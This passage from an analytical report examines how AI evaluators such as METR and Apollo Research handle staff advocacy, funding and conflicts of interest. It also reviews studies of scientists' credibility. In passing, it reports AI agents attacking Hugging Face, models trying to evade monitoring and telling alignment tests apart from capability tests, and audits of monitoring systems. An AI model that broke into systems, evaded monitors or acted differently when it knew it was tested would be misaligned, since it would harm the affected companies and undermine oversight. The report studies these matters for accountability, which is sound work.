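Cotra also went further than METR on what should be done. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because more capable agents will keep looking for weaknesses. She wanted companies, researchers and governments to develop minimum standards so that models would no longer be motivated to cheat. She said the problem could not be solved without rules that are "enforced uniformly and fairly".

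METR's official proposal for investigating incidents was voluntary for companies, but Cotra was calling for enforceable rules, although she did not name a law or an agency. Axios introduced her as a METR researcher and printed her remarks without the disclaimer from her website, so readers would have had good reason to assume that her view was METR's.

In his personal comments, Greenblatt pointed out weaknesses in the investigation. He half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation", after the slang for low-quality AI output, because the team had relied so heavily on AI models. According to Kahn, he wrote in a long post on X that the models' analysis often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident. Kahn saw this as a problem for OpenAI, which planned to use AI models to monitor other models' reasoning. The comments also gave readers a reason to be more careful with Greenblatt's own report,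 which a staff member trying only to increase its influence would be unlikely to do.

Other writers combined METR's report and Cotra's post. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quoted her takeover comparison. *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover* introduced her as one of the lead investigators before quoting the same comparison. Platformer summarised both the report and the post, then concluded from the report that AI models had already advanced beyond people's ability to understand and control them. That conclusion goes well beyond the investigators' account of one incident, and Platformer used it to support slowing AI development.

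### The Senate briefing

In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a private Senate briefing by Cotra; Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his warnings about AI; and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Sanders told his colleagues in a letter that the experts would discuss "this recent incident" and the dangers AI posed for humanity. He also mentioned a viral post by Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic and thought a pause could be a solution.

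The briefing took place on 16 September. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reports that Hinton attended the closed briefing at the Capitol and warned afterwards that there was perhaps a year left to set limits on AI. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, interviewed Tegmark after the briefing. Tegmark wanted an "FDA for AI", modelled on the American agency that approves medicines. The briefing was private, so Cotra's invitation is better evidence of how Sanders saw her than of what she wanted senators to do.

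The Next Web introduced her only as an independent researcher, without mentioning METR. It contrasted the three speakers with the AI industry and said they had "no direct stake" in how Congress wrote the rules. The privacy professionals' association IAPP also called her an independent researcher in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, while Common Dreams called her "an AI safety researcher".

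Both labels are defensible, since Cotra was independent of OpenAI and studies AI safety. But "independent researcher" usually suggests someone who works alone, and leaving out her employer, METR, hides a possible interest. METR could gain access and influence from a law requiring outside evaluation, even if Cotra earned nothing from it. She did not write the articles, so the outlets are more responsible for the omission than she is. Still, The Next Web did not tell its readers where she worked, which is what they would most need to know to judge whether she had a stake.

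Senior civil servants at the British AI Security Institute would have had much less room to call for enforced rules.

### METR's Notes

METR also publishes its staff's informal work on its own website, in a series called *Notes* that it labels unpolished. The series had 20 entries between August 2025 and mid-November 2026, and METR names authors for 17 of them in its summaries.

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a simple eight-parameter model that predicted AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. He based it on a more complicated model from the AI Futures Project, which is led by Apollo board member Daniel Kokotajlo. Hobbhahn's two-year forecast to the Senate in September is not directly comparable, because Kwa predicted a date while Hobbhahn said what could happen, and AI had advanced between the two forecasts. But the forecasts show that evaluators' staff do not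 all work from the same timetable.

Kwa also described an exercise in which METR researchers pretended for two hours that they had AI systems able to complete tasks that take a person about 200 hours. The exercise may help researchers think about their future work, but it isn't evidence about what AI will do. The label on *Notes* lets METR share it without giving it the same standing as its randomised trials.

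Only some of the speculation in *Notes* suggests danger. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a popular benchmark, so scores on the benchmark can exaggerate how useful AI agents are. In 2025, Vincent Cheng and Kwa found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google struggled to evade monitoring. More worryingly, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor reported in November 2026 that recent models were getting better at distinguishing tests of their alignment from tests of their abilities.

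METR's staff have used some of their notes to explain policy. Miles Kodama, Michael Chen and Garrett Xu wrote a summary for people who work at AI companies, covering California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and other rules. It is a legal reference and contains little campaigning for any law.

Opinions in this series are harder to separate from METR's own than those on Cotra's Substack. Readers can infer from "unpolished" that the work may contain mistakes, but not whether METR agrees with it. METR hosts the series, so a journalist could easily report Kwa's date as METR's forecast. Some authors reduce this risk themselves, as Kwa did with the disclaimer on his July note.

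### When the writer runs the organisation

Founders and chief executives often speak for their organizations when they write under their own names. In 2024, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on LessWrong that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. Her post explained METR's contracts and priorities, so readers could not sensibly treat it as one employee's opinion.

Barnes also writes in the *Notes* series, where in September 2026 she and four colleagues described a monitor that checks and blocks individual actions by AI agents during tests. According to METR, they set out what would have to be true for the monitor to be effective, the evidence for each point and the remaining gaps. The note is careful technical writing, much like METR's official research, and her name on it is not a sign that she disagrees with METR's position.

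Hobbhahn has been more explicit about what he expects and wants, both in his account of testifying to the Senate and in his essay on AGI safety products. He published the essay under his own name, but it became part of Apollo's official justification for converting into a company.

If Hobbhahn wrote that his views do not represent Apollo, the disclaimer would mean little, because he leads the organisation and can act on them. Cotra's disclaimer is more believable because a METR researcher can hold opinions her colleagues reject. Readers of Hobbhahn's writing get a direct account of the beliefs that guide Apollo, and they can hold Apollo responsible for them.

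### Signatures

Staff can also sign open letters to express a view without committing their employer. METR's Charles Foster endorsed conditions for testing when he signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, but that is weak evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

A wide range of people have signed letters about the dangers of AI. In 2023, hundreds of researchers signed a statement that treated the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. An evaluator who signed such a statement would be agreeing with the heads of the companies whose models evaluators test.

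The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" called on the US government to begin planning for a coordinated slowdown in the development of frontier models. Import AI put the number of signatories at about 1,337, and Platformer described them as employees of technology companies. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Support for a slowdown therefore doesn't by itself distinguish an evaluator from the industry it examines. Investors complained that leading companies were talking about a slowdown because they wanted regulation that would protect their position.

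A signature is also limited evidence, because it shows that someone accepted a short text but not how confident they were or which parts they would have changed. Cotra's post is far more useful for judging her assumptions, because she explains the steps between an incident at one company and a possible takeover.

### Candour or deniable advocacy?

One argument for personal writing is that it makes it easier for readers to allow for beliefs that staff would hold anyway. Cotra, one of the three people who interpreted the agents' behaviour, wrote in her post that she thinks it was a major warning of an AI takeover. Readers of the post can return to the report and check whether this belief affected her description of the agents' motives. She also wrote that she had expected something less serious, which suggests that the evidence changed her mind, although readers have only her word for what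 she expected.

A critic could reply that an organization still benefits from a claim when a disclaimer makes the writer responsible for it. People paid attention to Cotra's comparison largely because METR had sent her to OpenAI. METR gained publicity from it and never had to defend the 50% figure. If the figure came to look foolish, METR could say it had never endorsed it. METR could benefit in this way even if nobody there had planned it.

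Politicians responded to the incident by calling for more auditing. On 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI a letter expressing alarm at the agents' behaviour and at reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. In text carried by Capitol Releases, the senator argued for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing", which his bill would require. Such a requirement would help evaluators, but his call for it is hard to trace to Cotra's opinions. He complained about the kind of limits that the investigators had disclosed in their official report, and he could have done so even if she had never written her post.

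The case for candour is therefore strongest for people who read the original post, with its disclaimer and reasoning, and weaker for those who saw Cotra's claim in a news article that identified her as METR's investigator and left out the disclaimer. When a staff member's interpretation of METR's work attracts this much attention, METR could reduce the confusion by saying publicly whether it agrees. It would lose some of the advantage of silence, and it might strain relations with the company it had just investigated.

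Another test of the arrangement is whether staff are equally free to publish opinions that don't help their employer. Greenblatt's joke and some of METR's *Notes* suggest that staff have considerable freedom on technical questions. It would be stronger evidence if a METR investigator publicly argued that the Hugging Face attack resulted mostly from broken tasks and poor security, and that no new laws were needed.

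## Do scientists lose public trust when they take a side?

METR says it generally puts rigour ahead of influence, which suggests that the two sometimes conflict. Many scientists think that not taking sides also protects their influence, because they expect people to stop believing experts who do. Social scientists have tested this, mostly in studies of trust in climate scientists, and the results depend heavily on what the scientist asks for.

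### Urging action and backing a measure

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published the best-known experiment in 2017. According to Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans read a short biography of Dave Wilson, an invented expert described to some as a climate scientist and to others as a television meteorologist. Each person then read one of six Facebook posts attributed to him. The first reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million, and the second also described the risks of climate change. The third gave the pros and cons of two policies, much as Pielke's honest broker would, and the fourth urged action without naming a policy. The fifth called for limits on power plant emissions, and the sixth called for more nuclear power plants.

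Only the nuclear post lowered Wilson's credibility, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes the loss as slight. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants at the time. Kotcher's team thought some readers may have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear power.

Only about 200 people read each post, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The posts were also mild. Kotcher's co-author Emily Vraga notes in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that the team tested no openly partisan statements and that participants rated every post as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether he advocated anything or not. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not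 to treat them as "a green light" to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

The same research group then tested other subjects in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), showing 2,453 Americans a newspaper article by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version gave only information, another proposed a law to warn the public, and a third proposed a law to impose a solution. Wilson's credibility fell by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale when he proposed compulsory yearly flu shots, and rose by 0.29 when he proposed warnings about climate change. Both proposals on severe weather also raised it, while neither proposal on marijuana had a clear effect. The researchers had mislabelled the buttons on the rating scale, which makes the exact sizes less reliable, though every group used the same faulty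 scale.

A more recent Dutch experiment also found a benefit. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) tested 996 people's reactions to a text by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found him more credible when he told them to do it than when he only described the effects, mainly because he seemed to care more about society. But garden tiles are not a topic most people feel strongly about. The advocating professor also admitted uncertainty and mentioned his own garden, so the advice itself may not have made him more credible.

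Most official statements by evaluators resemble something in these experiments. Chris Painter's account to the Senate of what OpenAI's agents did is closest to Wilson's post about carbon dioxide. Apollo's proposals to the Senate and AVERI's campaign for audits are closer to Wilson's calls for particular measures. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed independent audits, so an evaluator that recommends them probably risks little trust for now. A pause in AI development is more like nuclear power, because it already divides senators. An evaluator that backed a pause would risk losing the trust of people who oppose it.

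Even a popular proposal could reduce trust if people suspected the motive behind it. A senator with no objection to stronger monitoring might still wonder whether Apollo, which sells monitoring, was using the danger to find customers. Some of Wilson's readers may have had a similar suspicion about nuclear power.

### Endorsing a candidate

The clearest evidence of harm comes from party politics. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang told a random half of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). The analysis covered the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

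Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), more than twice the existing gap between them and Biden supporters. Their trust in the journal's impartiality fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Zhang also offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants. About 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. This difference matters more than the ratings because people were turning down health information during a surge in cases.

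The endorsement also lowered trust in US scientists in general, but by much less, 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates. The experiment measured reactions only once, so it can't show how long they lasted. Zhang doubts that an endorsement by a less famous publication would harm the reputation of scientists as a whole.

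Zhang attributes the contrast with Kotcher's results to the kind of advocacy, because supporting a policy involves less political commitment than telling people how to vote. But Kotcher's advocate was also an individual, while *Nature* is an institution, and people may judge institutions more harshly for taking sides. These experiments can't separate the two explanations.

None of the evaluators' policy statements described so far comes close to endorsing a candidate. The nearest example is Ajeya Cotra's appearance at Bernie Sanders's Senate briefing, but speaking at a politician's event falls far short of asking people to vote for him. Voters who dislike Sanders might still hold the connection against METR. Similarly, some opponents of the Trump administration may distrust CAISI's test results just because CAISI carries out the administration's instructions.

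### Protests and personal posts

Two recent experiments found that scientists lose some credibility when they engage in activism. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes activism, which is direct public action such as demonstrations and campaigns, from advocacy, which is using expertise to recommend solutions through conventional channels.

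In one experiment, 491 Americans each read about two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave public lectures and spoke to the media. Readers considered the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. In a second experiment, 636 Americans compared a scientist who had taken part in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. Readers again rated the activist worse, and this time they also trusted the activist's field less.

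The first experiment has a weakness that matters for evaluators. The activist also told readers that he or she saw no strong divide between research and activism, and readers may have objected to this more than to the rallies. Cotra did the opposite when she separated her opinion of the Hugging Face attack from METR's report, but the experiment can't show whether such a disclaimer helps.

In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) asked 2,856 Americans about protests against oil and gas drilling. As Thürmer and colleagues describe the study, a scientist who joined the protests was no less credible than one who only endorsed them. This does not necessarily contradict the results above, because the study did not include a scientist who stayed out of the dispute, so both could have lost credibility by the same amount.

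The most relevant evidence for staff who write under their own names is about social media. In *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg examined Twitter posts by 98,000 scientists and found a good deal of political opinion. They then asked 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists to rate invented academics with different political affiliations. Respondents rated the politically neutral academics most credible, and stronger political posts reduced credibility more. Cotra's post was about AI agents rather than a political party, so it may have hurt her credibility less than a partisan post would have.

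*Values in environmental research* reports two experiments suggesting that scientists can also lose credibility by stating their values openly. The effect seems to depend partly on whether the audience shares those values and whether the scientist is recommending a policy. An evaluator who admits to fearing an AI takeover may therefore lose some readers' trust, even though the admission helps those readers check for bias.

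### What people say they want

Surveys address a different question, whether people approve of scientists taking part in policy at all. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. 23% of people disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and 19% disagreed that scientists should communicate their findings to politicians.

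About a quarter of respondents typically chose the middle of the scale, so it doesn't follow that 77% wanted advocacy. Support came disproportionately from people who already trusted scientists, while conservatives and people on the right were less favourable. In a US survey cited by Thürmer and colleagues, 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates. A scientist who takes a side may therefore please people who already trusted scientists and annoy those who didn't.

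People can approve of advocacy in principle but object to a proposal they dislike. Cologna and colleagues asked about scientists in general and didn't name a policy. They also relied on online surveys, which probably overrepresented educated people in some countries.

Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, a June 2026 review of research on climate scientists, found no consistent evidence that advocacy either strengthens or weakens their credibility. The effects tend to be modest and depend on the audience, the issue and the kind of advocacy. It is therefore too simple to say that any advocacy destroys trust, as is commonly believed, or that scientists can say whatever they like without losing it.

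### The cost of surprising people

Trust also depends on what people expect from a scientist. Beall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, which led some readers to believe that climate scientists mainly want to inform the public and led others to believe that they want to persuade it. A persuasive message reduced trust among readers who expected information, but increased it among those who expected persuasion. Similarly, Zhang found that Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who had been sure of one.

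This gives evaluators a practical reason to describe themselves accurately. Apollo says that policy recommendations are part of its work, so its proposals to the Senate should surprise few people who have read its website. METR presents itself mainly as a source of evidence, so if it began campaigning for a pause, it would probably lose more trust than an organisation that had always said it wanted one. Pielke objects to stealth advocacy because it harms science and democracy, and these results suggest that it is also a bad strategy for the advocate once people find out.

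### From climate scientists to AI evaluators

None of these researchers asked people about METR, Apollo or any other AI evaluator, so their results are only indirect evidence about evaluators. Researchers could test this directly by adding a call for audits to some copies of a METR report and a call for a pause to others, then asking voters, journalists and congressional staff how much they believed the findings.

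Evaluators are much less familiar to the public than climate scientists or *Nature*, which Zhang introduced to participants as one of the world's most prestigious journals. Zhang cites economic models in which people who are unsure about a source judge it by whether its messages fit what they already believe. If these models are right, one unwelcome statement could damage trust in a little-known evaluator more than trust in a well-known source. Staying out of politics would not prevent this, because the statement wouldn't have to be about policy. Someone who thinks AI is harmless might distrust METR for reporting that agents had broken into another company.

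The general public may also be the wrong audience to study, because evaluators depend heavily on a small number of officials, researchers and company employees. *Advocacy*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes credibility with the public from credibility with other scientists, who can judge the quality of the work. But NIST staff reportedly objected to Paul Christiano before he had produced any results there. Companies might also refuse access to an evaluator that campaigned against them, even if they considered its tests excellent, and ratings of a fictional scientist don't measure that risk.

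Trust matters more when people can't check a claim for themselves. Anyone can look up the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but the public can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Readers of such a report have to rely more on their opinion of the evaluator, so even a small loss of trust could affect whether they accept its conclusions.

Politics also makes prediction harder, because the parties have not settled into fixed positions on AI, whereas climate change had divided Americans for years by the time Kotcher's team invented Dave Wilson. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, both want tougher rules for AI developers. A proposal that both parties support today could become as divisive as compulsory flu shots, and voters might then trust an evaluator less for having supported it. If a word such as "safety" became a sign of loyalty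 to one party, evaluators could also seem partisan without changing what they say.

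## Who pays the evaluators, and how do they handle conflicts of interest?

The two main potential funders of evaluators are AI companies and AI safety donors, and money from either could make people distrust an evaluator's recommendations. The companies usually benefit from reassuring results about their models. The donors give money because they think advanced AI is dangerous, so they may find alarming results easier to believe. METR and Apollo Research have both received money from AI safety donors, but METR refuses payment from the companies it tests, while Apollo asks for it.

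### METR's donors

METR's first large award came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a fundraising initiative based at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR. METR would study autonomous AI agents, and RAND would concentrate on misuse.

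The Audacious Project presents ambitious proposals to a group of wealthy donors. The group includes the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, and few people would consider any of them AI safety advocates. The project's other choices that year included a team of forensic anthropologists in Argentina and a foundation that protects the Great Barrier Reef. In its announcement, METR didn't identify which donors paid for its share.

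On 14 August 2026, METR announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months, more than four times its Audacious award. It plans to spend the money on risk assessments, incident investigations, tests of companies' monitoring systems and research into whether AI is speeding up its own development. Donors often spread a commitment over several years, so this total is not METR's annual income.

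On its About page, METR thanks a varied group of supporters. The Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation are long-established American charities with broad interests. Others are people who made fortunes in technology or finance, including Dylan Field, co-founder of the design software company Figma, and staff of the trading firm Jane Street. Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are much closer to effective altruism or the AI safety community.

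METR also receives government money from the UK AI Security Institute, which is both a funder and a partner, and from the European AI Office, which pays for technical help with assessing loss of control. METR describes the European contract as a small part of its income. The office has to enforce rules on AI companies, and its need for METR's advice depends partly on how seriously it takes loss of control.

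METR's list names its donors but gives no amounts, so an outsider can see that METR has many donors but not whether one of them provides half the money. Epoch AI's *Support us* gives dates and, in most cases, sums, such as the $195,000 that Epoch received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in May 2026 and the $451,000 it received from the fund in October. METR treats some financial information as sensitive, and *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects that METR sorts into six levels of secrecy. Some donors may have good reasons for wanting privacy, but METR could publish the share that comes from its largest donor without naming anyone.

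### The donations METR refuses

METR takes no money from AI companies, and it has extended this rule to their employees. According to its donation page, METR cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" also rule out gifts that employees make through donor-advised funds, which many wealthy Americans use. These funds are accounts held by a charity. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends where the charity should send it.

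The rule used to be much looser. In an earlier fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such donations stayed below 50% of its funding. Almost half of METR's budget could therefore have come from people whose salaries and shares depended on the companies it was testing. Barnes gave this as an example of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

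She also explained why METR needed so much money. Companies' arguments that their models were safe increasingly depended on details of the training, so METR wanted researchers who could follow them. Many such people could work at an AI company instead, where pay was rising quickly. An evaluator that refuses company money therefore has to use donations to compete with those salaries.

The stricter rule costs METR money, because AI company employees who own valuable shares and worry about AI are among its most likely donors. Giving up that money is better evidence that METR wants to be independent than a general statement in favour of independence. But the ban, as METR words it, applies to employees and doesn't mention people who have left an AI company with their shares, or investors who never worked there.

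### Free models and good relations

METR accepts free access to AI companies' models. Barnes wrote that several companies provided it for research even when METR was not doing an evaluation for them. The visiting team used about $400,000 worth of this access in the Hugging Face investigation alone. METR discloses this support and does not count it as funding, but it saves METR money just as a donation would.

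If a company stopped giving METR free access to a public model, METR could pay for it, particularly now that it has raised $71 million. But it could not buy access to an unreleased model, a company's internal records or interviews with its staff at any price.

METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for strong working relationships with companies influenced how it designed the exercise. One result was a "silent exit option", which would let a company leave the exercise without a public announcement. If companies with bad results were more likely to leave, the published report would make the industry look safer than it was.

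METR also had to decide whether each removal of confidential material was important enough to tell readers about. It calls this a subjective judgement, and it did not mark some removals of interesting supporting details. The companies received a draft one week before publication for their information, not for their approval, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

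In September 2026, Curi reported that some people in the White House and some AI executives saw existing evaluation groups as too closely tied to leading AI companies. METR responded that it doesn't take funding from these companies. This is a good answer to the charge that they pay METR, but it doesn't address a company's power to stop inviting METR back.

### From Open Philanthropy to METR

METR's oldest link to Open Philanthropy, the AI safety camp's largest funder, dates from when METR was a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Open Philanthropy gave ARC two general support grants in 2022, $265,000 in March and $1.25 million in November. ARC could spend this money as it chose, including on its theoretical research, so the grants don't show how much went to the evaluation team that later became METR.

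METR has kept more distance from Open Philanthropy since leaving ARC at the end of 2023. It calls the Audacious award its "first institutional-scale funding", which implies that Open Philanthropy had not given it a comparable grant earlier. Its current list of supporters includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving, as the grantmaker has been called since November 2025. But the list ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution.

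On the same page, METR says it wants independent funding so that it can pursue the most promising research and help keep that research accurate. METR does not apply these reasons to Open Philanthropy by name, but they would fit, because the couple whose fortune funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants had invested in Anthropic, a company METR assesses.

More recently, METR has reportedly received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funds, but it mentions no such payment in its list of supporters or its announcement of the Audacious award. RAND's *Canary* confirms that METR and RAND shared the Audacious money. It adds that RAND's own discretionary funds and partners support related research, but this does not show that METR received a separate payment. If METR did receive the $10 million, it is less distant from Coefficient Giving than its list of donors suggests, although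 a funder has less influence over an evaluator when another organisation chooses the recipient.

METR also works with staff from Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In October 2026, METR published the results of another joint project, in which one employee from each organisation spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. So METR can refuse a funder's money and still publish work that the funder partly paid for.

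### Apollo's grants, fees and investors

Open Philanthropy, the AI safety camp's main funder, helped create Apollo and then helped keep it going. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, the month after Apollo announced itself, for research on whether AI models are safe and aligned, with a focus on detecting deception. In 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,178,700 for general support, bringing the total to about $3.7 million. It made both grants under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

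Apollo Research also charges for its work, so companies can pay it to evaluate their models. In January 2026, when it became a company, it announced its first investment round, led by the venture capital firm 50Y. The other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo did not state how much it had raised, but it wrote that more people had wanted to invest than it had room for.

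Apollo describes its investors as people who understand and support its mission. That may well be true, but investors normally also expect the company to become more valuable, and Apollo raised this money to develop products. Its value will depend partly on how many customers buy its monitoring software. Philanthropy still pays for some of its research and governance work. Apollo says it had told its foundation funders that it might one day become a company, so they had some warning that their grants could help build a business.

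Apollo's mix of income makes it less dependent on any one kind of payer than it was in 2023. If philanthropists lost interest in scheming research, it could still earn fees and sell software. The mix also creates more potential conflicts of interest, because in the same year a company might pay Apollo for evaluations, consider buying its monitoring software and be the subject of an alarming report.

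### Why Apollo wants to be paid

In its November 2025 norms, Apollo Research says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay "a fair market value" until a better arrangement exists. It wants evaluation to become a thriving industry modelled on larger, established ones, and argues that such an industry has to pay evaluators fairly. This differs from the common assumption that an evaluator is more independent if the company it tests does not pay it.

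Paying evaluators market rates has some advantages. An evaluator that works for free or for a token fee needs donors to cover its costs, so only groups that appeal to donors can survive. A market price also makes it easier to see what each side is giving the other. If a company paid ten times the usual fee, the excess would look like an attempt to buy goodwill. Free model use has no agreed price, so it is harder to judge how much METR owes the companies that provide it.

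Apollo supports this arrangement with four rules on conflicts of interest:

- It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- It refuses other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating that organisation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results.

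The ban on payment by result stops a company from offering Apollo a bonus for concluding that a model does not scheme. But the company can still hire a different evaluator next time, and Apollo will know that when it writes its report. The ban on other grants and investments stops a company from adding a large gift to a modest contract. It wouldn't stop the company from buying Apollo's monitoring software, because a purchase is neither a grant nor an investment.

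Excluding people with a financial interest is stricter than requiring them to disclose it, since a researcher who owns shares in OpenAI could not work on an evaluation of OpenAI. The published summary doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a spouse's shares or a job offer would count. The exclusion applies to individuals and leaves open what happens when one of Apollo's investors owns part of the company under evaluation.

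Anthropic's behaviour somewhat supports Apollo's position, but its stated views support it less. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. When it announced the agreement, Anthropic wrote that pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, several companies pay into a common fund and someone else chooses the evaluators, so no company can punish an unfavourable report by withholding a fee.

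Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic pays Accenture, but Accenture can meet the financial part of this more easily than a small evaluator can because the fee is tiny compared with its other income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says that small organisations can become directly dependent on the companies whose products they assess. The danger of accepting a fee therefore depends more on how much the evaluator needs future fees than on the fee itself.

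### METR's "reasonable person" test

METR's conflict-of-interest policy covers the staff who carry out its assessments. The policy, as quoted by Bak-Coleman, uses a thought experiment rather than relying only on a list of forbidden relationships. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed to the assessment. They then imagine publishing all of it and consider whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

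The test is sensible. It concerns how a conflict would look to an outsider, so researchers can't pass just by being sure of their own honesty. The word "materially" excludes trivial connections, such as having once attended a company's conference. Staff also have to consider what each person did, since an Anthropic shareholder would damage trust more by writing the conclusions of a report on the company than by fixing the software that produced its graphs.

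METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and discloses any others in the relevant report. Its disclosure of an evaluator's job talks with Anthropic went further than the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist required, so METR's own test can catch conflicts that the shared standard misses. METR's staff contributed to that standard, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), so METR bears some responsibility for the gaps.

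Bak-Coleman gives a less favourable example. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others. The report's checklist doesn't cover past employers, so his recent job does not appear there. A reasonable person might not mind, because someone who has worked at OpenAI knows where to look for problems, but might object strongly if Cunningham still owned OpenAI shares. Without such details, readers have to trust METR to judge how they would react.

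The main weakness of the test is that METR's staff have to guess how people who don't share their assumptions would react, and they have an interest in guessing that those people would be satisfied. An evaluator surrounded by colleagues who used to work at AI companies may come to see that background as normal. METR could reduce the problem by asking a few outsiders, including critics, to apply the test to real cases.

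### Shareholders behind the charities

Both policies deal mainly with what companies pay and what staff own. The writer SE Gyges and Bak-Coleman have raised a different objection, about the donors. Some rich people invest in AI companies and also give money to charities that support the evaluators assessing those companies. A donor with shares in Anthropic could have a financial interest in what an evaluator says about Anthropic, even if Anthropic never pays the evaluator.

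Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented family. A father invests in an AI company his son and daughter started. The son gives his shares to his sister and founds an evaluator funded by their father's charity. The evaluator then assesses the family company. Bak-Coleman argues that no question in the Forum's checklist would reveal the conflict. He also asks how people would react if investors in oil or tobacco companies used the same arrangement to fund those industries' inspectors.

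AI has similar connections, though they are looser than in his example. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round, in 2021. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving. Tallinn provides most of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR lists the fund and Schmidt Sciences among its supporters. Any or all of these investors may have sold their Anthropic shares since 2021.

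The most specific claim about a current holding comes from Bass (2026), a hostile critic who published his account on X in September. He wrote that Moskovitz had put his Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, which he and Tuna created. By Bass's account, the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and made up most of the foundation's investments. These figures need confirmation from a better source. People will be able to check them in the foundation's tax returns, because American private foundations have to publish returns that list their grants and investments.

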